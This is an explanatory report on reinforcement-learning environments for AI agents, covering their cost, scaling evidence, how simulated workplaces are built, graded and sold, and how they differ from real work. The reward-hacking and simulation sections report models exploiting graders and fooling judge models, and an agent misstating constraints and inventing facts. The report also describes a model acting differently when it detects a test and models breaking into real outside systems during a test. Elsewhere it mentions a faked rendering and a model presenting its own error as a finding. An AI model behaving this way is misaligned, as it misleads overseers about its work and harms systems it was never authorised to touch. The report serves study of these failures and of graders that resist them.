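Whether that is a lot depends on the cost of computing. At $480 per task, one training run on 6.6 million tasks costs about $3.2 billion. Erdil estimated R1's hardware costs at about $1 million for 6 × 10²³ operations, which scales up to about $1 billion for the full budget. The first figure is about three times the second, in line with the markup Greenblatt suspected. Computing for five runs would cost between $5 billion and $16 billion. Mechanize's argument would then justify most of the price range. At Greenblatt's ratio of ten dollars on computing to one on tasks, a lab would spend $0.5 billion to $1.6 billion on tasks, or roughly $75 to $240 each.

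Greenblatt thought that a leading lab could reasonably spend a billion dollars, less than a twentieth of the roughly $30 billion he expected OpenAI to spend in 2025. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each (about an hour of a software engineer's time) or 100,000 at $10,000 each. So a large AI company could afford 6,000 years of practice, but only if each task took very little human labour. Teams can reduce the labour per task by producing many tasks from one piece of work, but those tasks would be less varied.

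### Whether better environments would speed progress up

Greenblatt's main objection was to people who told him that RL had so far used poor environments and that progress would jump once labs got good ones. He replied that labs had been buying better environments all along, and that this probably accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his view, the steady trend in AI abilities is the sum of many such advances, each of which seems dramatic to the people working on it. If labs now put more effort into environments, they will take it from other work that was nearly as useful. He therefore expected better environments to help sustain the trend rather than speed it up.

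Limits on computing support the same conclusion, because the thousandfold scale-up in Mechanize's estimate can happen only once. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) that if labs kept multiplying their RL computation by ten every few months, it would catch up with their total training computation within about a year and then have to grow more slowly.

Extrapolating the trend, Greenblatt projected that by about September 2028 AI systems could complete half of all easily checked, self-contained software tasks that take a professional a month. Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild came more than two years before that date. One success doesn't show that models can complete half of all such tasks, and MirrorCode suits models unusually well because each task comes with a perfect specification. Still, the result suggests that progress on this kind of work has been at least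 as fast as he expected. The argument about causes remains unsettled because labs do not publish which environments their models trained on.

### Recording people at work

Tom Davidson proposed in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that, for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would give 4,000 months of experience, or about 333 years, per job.

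These are working years. In round-the-clock years, the unit Mechanize uses, they come to about 76 per job, so if the economy has around 1,000 distinct jobs, the recordings would add up to about 76,000 such years. That is more than ten times Mechanize's figure of 6,000, but the people making the recordings would have been doing the work anyway. However, a million workers and their employers would have to agree to the recording. Davidson sees employers' refusal as the larger uncertainty. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because an AI system would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

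The two numbers also measure different things. A recording shows one way of doing the work, with no grader and no way to try again. A model can imitate it but cannot practise on it unless someone builds an environment from it.

Davidson accepts that today's methods would need millions of examples per task. His estimate that 300 years of recordings would be enough, like the rest of his case, depends on automated AI researchers first inventing a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. A human trainee who becomes competent in three years uses about a hundredth of that experience, so his estimate leaves a hundredfold margin. Forethought estimates that language models now learn from at least 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. If the same gap held for learning a job, which nobody has measured, learning methods would have to become about a thousand times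 more efficient before 300 years of recordings were enough.

### Variety against volume

Task-time is the same whether a model spends 6,000 years in 100 simulated offices or in 100,000. Davidson, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes three things a company's data can lack: quantity (more of the same kind), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (skills that the data does not contain at all). Mechanize's arithmetic measures only quantity, although its founders also call for thousands of diverse environments.

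In October 2026 He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each kind of growth is worth. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, software repair, web and application tasks. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task separately, each over a 32-fold range. They then tested the models on held-out tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

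loss = K × D^(−α) + floor

Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one kind of data, and the floor is the loss that remains however much of that data is added. A larger exponent α means the loss falls faster as D grows. If α is 0.26, doubling D cuts the loss above the floor by about 16%, because 2^(−0.26) is about 0.835.

| What a developer doubles | Exponent α | Cut in the removable loss |
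|---|---|---|
| Distinct worlds (code repositories, apps, websites) | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structural variants of a world (different tools or rules) | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% |
| New content in the same world, with the same tools | 0.07 | 5% |

A developer would need about five times as many worlds, or 14 times as many tasks, to halve the removable loss. More attempts would barely help. This order, with worlds first, then tasks, then attempts, held in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject. Extra tasks added almost nothing when there were few environments. In one comparison, He and colleagues kept the computation and the number of environments constant, but drew the 64 environments from eight code repositories instead of one. Success on repositories new to the model rose from 18.0% to 26.1%.

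If this holds for frontier models, a developer who buys 6,000 years of tasks in a handful of simulated workplaces will waste most of the money. But distinct worlds cost more than extra tasks. He and colleagues calculate that a new world is the best purchase only if it costs less than about $40, and that a code repository with working tests probably costs more. Above that price, adding tasks to existing worlds is better value.

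The evidence comes from small models. By the paper's figures, its largest run used roughly eight million times less computation than Mechanize's budget. He and colleagues claim only the ordering of the exponents, not their exact values, and say someone still has to check the ordering at frontier scale.

Smaller studies from 2026 mostly agree that variety helps, with weaker evidence:

- *Forge* (2026) compared training on ten kinds of optimisation problem with training on three, using the same total amount of data. The wider set scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests and the narrower one 53.0, a very small difference.
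- In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model that trained on 20,000 artificial problems across four environments did better on mathematics, which it had not practised, than one that trained on 25,000 real coding-contest problems.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) found that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, and described this as diminishing returns. The second step added only ten environments and the first added 25, so a smaller gain was to be expected anyway.

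None of these experiments went far beyond similar problems. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training carries over to less similar tasks. At Meta, the researchers trained a model in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In preliminary experiments, the model's scores in the other three environments fell as its score in the training environment rose.

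Practice carried over well from environments that gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Realism was not the reason. The laboratory is essentially a harder version of the household, with similar objects to pick up and move, yet practice on Sokoban carried over to it better than household practice did. Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, and performance in unfamiliar environments improved. Their model had 8 billion parameters and trained in one environment at a time, so the results do not show what happens when a large model practises in thousands of environments. They do suggest that an hour in one environment can be worth much more than an hour in another, a difference that a total in years leaves out.

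The amount of practice needed also seems to depend on pretraining. According to the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), practice transfers well among mathematics, code and science, which pretraining data covers heavily, and hardly at all from abstract logic, which it covers thinly. Training only on very hard problems can also damage performance on simpler related ones. If the survey is right that pretraining coverage explains the difference in transfer, R1 is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Its RL used mathematics, code, science and logic problems, so most of its practice was in the subjects where transfer is strongest. Jobs that leave few public records, such as reconciling invoices, could need far more task-time per skill than an estimate based on R1.

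## 2025 to 2026: how simulated workplaces are built, graded and sold

Models are estimated to need practice on millions of tasks, and someone has to build most office tasks before a model can practise them. By January 2026, building them had become an industry. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling environments to AI labs, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

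Restocking a warehouse illustrates the process well because a company's records usually show how the job turned out. Suppose a distributor of plumbing parts is running low on a valve. The warehouse manager e-mails a buyer. The usual supplier is late, so the buyer asks a colleague in the company chat about another supplier, gets the finance team to approve a higher price, and orders 400 valves. Twelve days later 380 arrive, three days before the warehouse would have run out. The evidence is in an e-mail thread, a chat channel, a stock spreadsheet, a purchase order and a delivery note.

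### From company records to a practice task

OOAK, a start-up in Paris, buys access to records like these from companies with 50 to 500 employees. Its chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, says it can, for example, link a stock order to the records that show whether the goods reached a warehouse. Shao (2026) reports in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* that Vouteau got the idea after offering OpenAI a tutoring product while at an earlier company. OpenAI was more interested in that company's maths problems, which came with answers researchers could check.

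The distributor would decide which records OOAK may read, and OOAK would copy them from the tools the distributor's staff use. Its software then gives each person the same substitute name in every record. If the buyer became "Marta" in the e-mails and "Jonas" in the chat, the records would no longer show that the person who asked about the second supplier also placed the order. The company, which used to call itself Ooak Data, writes on its website that it also alters dates and proprietary content while preserving the structure. The dates have to move together, or the records might show the valves arriving before anyone ordered them. OOAK's staff check the result for identifying details, and the distributor must approve a sample before any lab receives the data.

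Butcher (2026), in *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR*, asked whether this protects employees and trade secrets well enough. Vouteau replied that labs care about how people work, not who does what. That explains why the labs don't need names, but a former colleague might still recognise someone from a year of messages. Consistent substitute names make the records more useful for training, but they also make people easier to recognise.

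To turn the history into a task, a developer must choose a starting moment, such as the morning the manager's e-mail arrived, and hide everything that came later. Code repositories make this easy, but Barber and Denain mention models that still found the solution to a programming task by looking up later versions of the program. Similarly, a model could find the warehouse answer in a delivery note left in a shared folder.

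The agent also needs software to work in. Kourabi and Patel describe one design, a sealed container that holds the application and, in a layer above it, a server that lists the actions the agent can take and carries them out in the application. Developers can combine several applications, so that a simulated colleague can change the request over chat while the agent is halfway through the job. The quality of the software copies varies. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless, buggy website copies that developers had made hastily with AI.

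Other developers invent the whole company. *BARC-Bench* (2026) includes a fictional logistics firm with 509 documents, messages and other records spread over nine services. Its developers keep the records consistent, so an e-mail can refer to a contract stored in one place and a pricing decision stored in another. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses software to generate a company as a network of employees, customers, contracts and support tickets, and to compute the right answer to each task from those records. Inventing the company avoids the privacy problem and gives exact answers, but the invented staff make only the mistakes and detours that the generator gives them.

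Careful developers put some of the mess of real workplaces back by hand. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, built by the data company Surge AI, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The shop has conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and a search tool that stops at ten results without warning. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, it received exactly ten, going back only to the 18th, and treated the list as complete.

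People who know the job usually write the instruction. Kourabi and Patel report that labs hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contracting firms to design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them. A good instruction leaves some of the difficulties for the agent to find in the files. Turing's product catalogue, *Agentic Environments*, includes a sales task in which the prices are in rupees and the exchange rate is in a separate spreadsheet, so an agent that misses the rate gets every figure 95 times too high. The warehouse instruction could be as short as "We're low on valves, please sort it out", with the second supplier's prices quoted per box of 20 and a later chat message withdrawing one of them.

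### Checking the grader against what happened

Dina (2026) reports in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* that OOAK's selling point is that labs can check an agent's result against what actually happened. This is simple when the task has a settled answer, such as how many valves arrived, but harder when the agent has to act. If the agent orders from a supplier the real buyer never used, no record shows when those valves would have arrived. The developer could mark every departure from history as wrong, but that would penalize an agent for making a better decision than the buyer did. The developer could instead write rules for how each supplier behaves, but then the result would depend on the developer's guesses as well as on the records.

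A sensible grader would therefore check that the order includes enough valves, arrives before the shelf is empty, and has a price that finance has approved. Real records help the developer set these requirements, since they show when the stock would have run out and what finance agreed to.

Tasks and their graders need testing before they are used in training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes how the model's developers decide which tasks to admit. They complete each task once with the same tools the agent will have, to prove that it can be done, because impossible tasks and very hard ones both produce low scores. They also run deliberately bad attempts, including one that does nothing, and confirm that these score lower.

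*Gaia2* (2026) tested its grader by altering correct solutions, some in ways that made them wrong and others in ways that did not matter, and checking whether it rejected only the wrong ones. In the warehouse example, a politer e-mail to the supplier should not affect the score, but an order for 40 valves instead of 400 should.

Many graders also give partial credit. Mehta and colleagues used a judging model to check each answer against a list of factual criteria, and rewarded the share that the answer met. This helps when every rollout in a group fails, because rollouts that meet six and eight of ten criteria still get different scores. However, an agent that picks the right supplier but orders only a tenth of the valves needed would earn most of the credit. Turing's default is a compromise in which the essential checks limit how much credit the others can add.

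### Tuning the difficulty

Barber and Denain's interviewees described a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One in 64 is 1.6% and one in 128 is 0.8%, so a lab that runs more rollouts can use harder tasks. The table gives the chance that a group of rollouts contains at least one success.

| Pass rate of the task | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
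| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |

Buyers distrust a pass rate of zero because the task may be impossible. Running more rollouts is a slow way to find out, since a task that a model fails 128 times in a row could still have a true pass rate of about 2%. One founder's solution was to have another expert attempt the task without seeing the answer.

Labs may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and the lab would rather use the computing on a harder task. Lack of signal does not explain the choice, because under GRPO the total weight of the passes at that rate is still 92% of its maximum.

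Labs also want tasks of varied difficulty. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves on the rest. Another wanted tasks that share skills. Another seller's catalogue, Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen*, advertises 500 tasks in a simulated company by how often current models fail them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 pass about 40% of the tasks on one try and 10 to 20% on all four of four tries. If every task had the same 40% pass rate, a model would pass only 2.6% of them four times in a row, so the set must contain some tasks that the models usually pass and others they almost always fail.

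Simulated workplaces become less useful as models improve. Jerry Wu, whose company Halluminate builds simulated financial work, estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, they would be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years.

### Reward hacking in simulated work

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking. One founder said that checking for it takes many iterations. Reward hacking matters most on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare. If two of 64 rollouts solve the task and six exploit a flaw in the grader, GRPO gives all eight the same weight, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to the exploit.

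Even widely used tasks often have gaps in their grading. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, in which researchers asked three leading models to cheat without showing them the grader's code. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Blocking one exploit often left others open. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives lower figures from a single attack on each task: 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. The methods differ too much to show whether newer benchmarks are safer. The single-attack figures probably understate how often a model in training would find an exploit, because it gets far more than one attempt.

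Office work allows another kind of cheating, which a check of the final records cannot catch. Researchers at Uber built a simulated customer-support desk and at first rewarded only the outcome, such as the right refund in the database. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the rewarded rollouts and made something up in about 3.8% of rollouts, but doesn't give the number of rollouts behind these percentages. The equivalent in the warehouse would be an agent that places a perfect order but falsely tells the manager that the supplier has confirmed a date.

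The Uber team extended the grader in response. It now compares factual claims in the agent's reply with what the tools returned, looks for forbidden values, and counts the records before and after each rollout to catch any that the agent created just to satisfy a check. Plato, a San Francisco start-up that simulates office jobs, also checks how an agent reached its result and whether it followed the rules.

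Grading free text requires a judging model, which an agent can learn to fool. In RL experiments in *Gaia2*, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code until the judge accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped this. A more accurate judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weaker judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76 to 82% of the time, and a better one, which agreed 92% of the time. Under the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Under the better one, the model still gained some credit that the panel rejected. These were medical and science questions, where a judge has less to read than it would in a folder of company records.

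The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random grader errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the model can exploit can stall or ruin the training run. In one of the studies it covers, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were blank. Developers therefore check that the grader rejects a do-nothing attempt before they admit a task. Turing lets fixed checks decide most of each score, limits how much a judging model can add, and has a second expert review the conditions that the task's author wrote.

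### One environment, several uses

The finished warehouse environment can serve as a benchmark as well as for training, because a developer can give the task to any model and report the pass rate without a learning step. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Benchmark failures can also guide training. Halluminate gave seven leading models 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best averaged 51%. Agents often left out required changes or relied on instructions that a later e-mail had replaced. Halluminate's business is to build training environments around the failures it finds. To keep a benchmark valid, a developer has to hold back tasks that the model never trains on, as Mehta and colleagues did with 150 of theirs.

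The environment can also produce examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate a good attempt, either an expert's own run or a successful rollout. Supervised training needs only one good example per task, while RL needs several attempts that differ in quality and a grader that can tell them apart. Supervised training is therefore attractive for jobs that are easy to demonstrate but hard to grade. One founder said that labs behind the frontier prefer it because large-scale RL is difficult to run.

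Models can learn to cheat from examples, though. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models imitated recorded attempts, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. In later RL, two began hacking within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed, while the other four hacked little or not at all. A developer who reuses successful rollouts as examples therefore has to check them for cheating, even if only a few contain it.

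### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain also asked about prices, which buyers and sellers rarely publish. The figure for website copies comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm.

| What a lab buys | Price in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
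| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The range for tasks is the most reliable of these figures, since founders and a researcher on the buying side agreed on it, while the $300,000 came from one interviewee. If there are four or five likely buyers, the exclusivity premium is about equal to what a seller would lose by turning away the other leading labs.

Copies of software are cheap by a lab's standards. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, which at $20,000 each comes to several million dollars. A lab can also reuse a copy for later models. Tasks cost more in total because labs need so many of them. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5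 million tasks, compared with the 6.6 million eight-hour tasks implied by Mechanize's estimate. How much Anthropic went on to spend is not public. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research in 2026 was about $19 billion.

Suppliers say their main difficulty is producing more without lowering quality. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and a researcher worried about contractors who let a language model write their tasks. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to help make their own jobs obsolete. That is almost $1.5 billion a year, or about $133 a day per contractor, which suggests that many work part-time.

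Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. It raised $16 million in October 2026, bringing its total to $19 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Halluminate, with nine employees, raised $30 million the same month, and Wu said that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers.

By then suppliers were also spending heavily on company records. The training-data company micro1 said in October that it would spend $1 billion on them within twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). OOAK pays $50,000 to $1 million per licence, and more for rare data. By 1 December it had signed about 70 organisations, including law firms, finance firms and research labs, and it was aiming for 200 by June 2027. At those prices, its licences so far would have cost between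 $3.5 million and $70 million. OOAK claims annual revenue of more than $100 million, extrapolated from its past two months, which would mean it earned about $17 million in those months. It does not name its customers.

### The doubt about a bubble

Shao's article on OOAK raises a doubt about how long this demand will last. Labs would have less reason to keep buying if practice on a few tasks also made their models better at similar ones. Vouteau answered that most of the job is extracting, anonymising and joining up the records. That would make OOAK hard to copy, but it doesn't show how many records a lab will want. He also said that training data will decide which lab pulls ahead now that their models perform about equally well, and he expects more companies to train their own models, which would bring new buyers.

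The best evidence for the doubt comes from Surge, which sells simulated workplaces. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model, on 1,000 tasks in Surge's simulated computer shop, with 16 rollouts per task. The model's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications, many of them unrelated to customer support, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. At the usual prices, the 1,000 training tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

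If transfer on this scale continues, a lab would not need a simulated version of every job. But the trained model still failed three quarters of the Toolathlon tasks, and did worst on those involving system monitoring and the note-taking program Notion. Mehta and colleagues also didn't train a second copy on a less realistic shop, so the gain may have come from general practice with tools rather than the shop's realism. In that case, labs could buy cheaper environments as well as fewer.

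Sellers may also lose business to their customers. OpenAI is building its own team to produce training data, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing substantially more of the work themselves. Demand may still last because tasks soon become too easy, and a lab that drops every task its model passes 70% of the time has to keep buying harder ones. But if skills transfer between suppliers' tasks, those already on the market would become obsolete sooner, because a model that learns to manage stock in one supplier's warehouse may pass most of a rival's warehouse tasks before the rival has sold them.

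## How far simulated work is from real work

A model that learns to restock a simulated warehouse may do worse in a real one. The fidelity gap is the difference between a model's performance in simulated work and in the real job. If the gap is small, a lab can prepare a model for most office work with environments it buys. If it is large, the lab will need access to real workplaces, as Reed expects. The gap has several causes, and developers can remove some far more cheaply than others.

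### Copied software and tidy instructions

Software is the most obvious cause of the gap. A copy of a stock system might accept an order that the original would block because the supplier's account is frozen, and a model that practised on the copy would not learn to check the account. Measuring the effect directly would require giving the same agent the same tasks in both systems, but developers build copies largely to avoid experimenting on a company's live system. The evidence is therefore mostly anecdotal, like the complaint about buggy website copies that Barber and Denain heard from a lab researcher.

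Training software can also fail in ways that have nothing to do with the job. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes how the developer Sergio Paniego trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the program that drew the picture ran out of time, or the scoring program was unavailable, the attempt scored zero, as if the painting were bad. Under GRPO, if four of eight attempts deserve to pass and a timeout gives one of the four a zero, that attempt's weight changes from +1.00 to −0.77, so training makes a good attempt less likely. Paniego changed the software to return no score for the affected attempts and left them out of the group.

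The effect of tidy instructions is easier to measure. Turing built Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar system in which agents schedule meetings with a limited view of other people's calendars. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. If identifying the calendars was the only added difficulty, the agents got that step right about 44% of the time. At that rate, an agent that had to identify three things from descriptions would get all three right less than a tenth of the time.

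Both figures come from simulated calendars, so neither measures the difference between a simulation and a real office. They show how far a developer can overstate an agent's ability by writing instructions more precise than a manager would give. The developer can fix this easily by rewording the instructions, without changing the environment.

Other requests are harder to reproduce because they make sense only to people who remember an earlier conversation. OpenAI found this problem in coding benchmarks. The bug reports and code changes that benchmark developers turn into tasks came from long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors, so the description, final code and tests do not always form a clean, separate task. A benchmark developer can leave the exchange out, which may make the task impossible, or condense it into an instruction that nobody on the project would have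 written.

### Missing colleagues and customers

A new employee who doesn't know which calendar to use will ask someone. Most simulated tasks give the agent nobody to ask, so in this respect the simulation can be harder than the job. In a study of AI-written code by METR, the evaluation organisation that helped to develop MirrorCode, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. For that reason, METR (2026) did not claim to have found a fundamental limit on their ability.

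Colleagues and customers also make work harder when they withdraw a price after quoting it, disagree about who may approve an order, or forget to say that the delivery address has changed. Developers can have a language model play the colleague or customer, but it may be more patient and consistent than a real one, and its only information about the situation is what the developer wrote into its instructions.

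The two effects work in opposite directions, and their sizes may differ from job to job. A developer could separate them by running the same tasks with no colleagues, with simulated colleagues, and with real people who answer questions and change their minds. Labs simulate colleagues partly because real people are expensive and cannot answer the same question identically for 64 rollouts.

### Graders that accept work an employer would reject

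The best evidence about graders comes from SWE-bench Verified. As Epoch AI explains, its grader applies an agent's fix to the program and runs two sets of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug should now pass, and a selection of tests that passed before should still pass, but nobody reads the code.

METR asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for three of the benchmark's code repositories. Agents from mid-2024 to mid- or late 2025 wrote the fixes. On average, the share the maintainers would have merged was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR also had them review fixes written by people and adjusted for how often they rejected those. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed.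 According to LeadDev, that share ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model.

Only some of the rejections were matters of taste. Some fixes were poorly written or broke unrelated code, and The Decoder reports that many left the underlying problem unsolved. The study was small, with four reviewers from three projects, and the agents it tested are now more than a year old. Still, if a lab used the same tests to grade a model in training, about half of the positive reinforcement would go to code that the projects would reject.

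Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a project's tests often check one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that works. A benchmark with both faults might give a roughly correct average score and still be a bad grader for training, because it would reward some bad fixes and penalise some good ones.

More elaborate grading does not always help. In another OpenEnv project, developers trained a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the pelican. The developers added a second model to judge the pictures, but its feedback gave the first model too little useful information.

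Employers also differ in the quality they want. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI models in late 2025 produced work worth a 7, which the researchers called minimally sufficient, on roughly 65% of tasks. When the required mark was a 9, or "superior", the chance of success never exceeded 50%. A grader set at 7 would therefore overstate how useful a model is to a firm that needs a 9, even if the simulated office were otherwise perfect.

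### Short tasks and long projects

Most practice tasks last minutes or hours, whereas a project at work can last weeks. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, uses projects that would take several weeks and include thousands of chat threads, e-mails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, every model met less than half of the criteria.

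Newer models do much better on a single day's work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where responsibilities changed and the agents had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

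Length alone does not explain these failures. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the card-strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen for long stretches without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. The game has fixed rules and a clear ending, while the files in a work project may contradict one another and there may be no clear sign that the work is finished. At the hardest setting, Astra won only 17% of runs, against an estimated 85% for the best human players, so long sequences of difficult choices still caused trouble even with fixed rules and a clear ending.

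A developer can lengthen a simulated project fairly easily, but each rollout then costs more. If a three-week project needed 15 times as much text as the tasks Mechanize priced, 64 rollouts would cost about $7,200 instead of $480. The higher cost gives labs a reason to keep training on shorter work.

### Models that notice the simulation

Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, report that their model sometimes behaves differently when it can tell that an environment is fake. RL could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. In a simulated warehouse, every message may matter to the task, the company's history may begin three months ago, and a missing price is always somewhere in the folder. A model that learned to exploit those regularities would score higher in training, but they wouldn't help it in a real warehouse, where most messages are irrelevant and some prices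 are known only to a supplier.

This cause can distort measurements of all the others. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its simulated score will be too high even if the software, instructions and grader are perfect. A developer could check for this by changing only the details of a task that give the simulation away and comparing the model's behaviour.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a configuration error had connected Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity tests, and that the models treated real outside systems as part of the simulation and broke into them.

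### Benchmarks made from real jobs

Researchers can give models work that people already do for pay, instead of estimating each cause separately. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and an average of 14, wrote tasks like those they do at work, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. A model receives reference files and produces something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and judges compare it with a professional's version. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the score on GDPval more than doubled between GPT-4o, from spring 2024, and GPT-5, from summer 2025.

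Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

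At the launch in October 2025, the agent Manus led with 2.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1% and GPT-5 with 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%, in figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last figure corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the same model.)

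Scale Labs, whose parent company created the Index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Human evaluation has a clearer advantage over automatic grading in cases like one The Decoder describes, where GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering that a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

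Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a set of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI then built a larger test with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

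*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, although it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

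Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

| Measure | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Work comparable to a professional's | 78.6% to 86.0% for five models from 2026 |
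| GDPval, as extended by Mercor | The same kind of work, on tasks kept private | 57.8% to 65.3% for the same models |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Work at least as good as a paid freelancer's | 15.8% for the best model |
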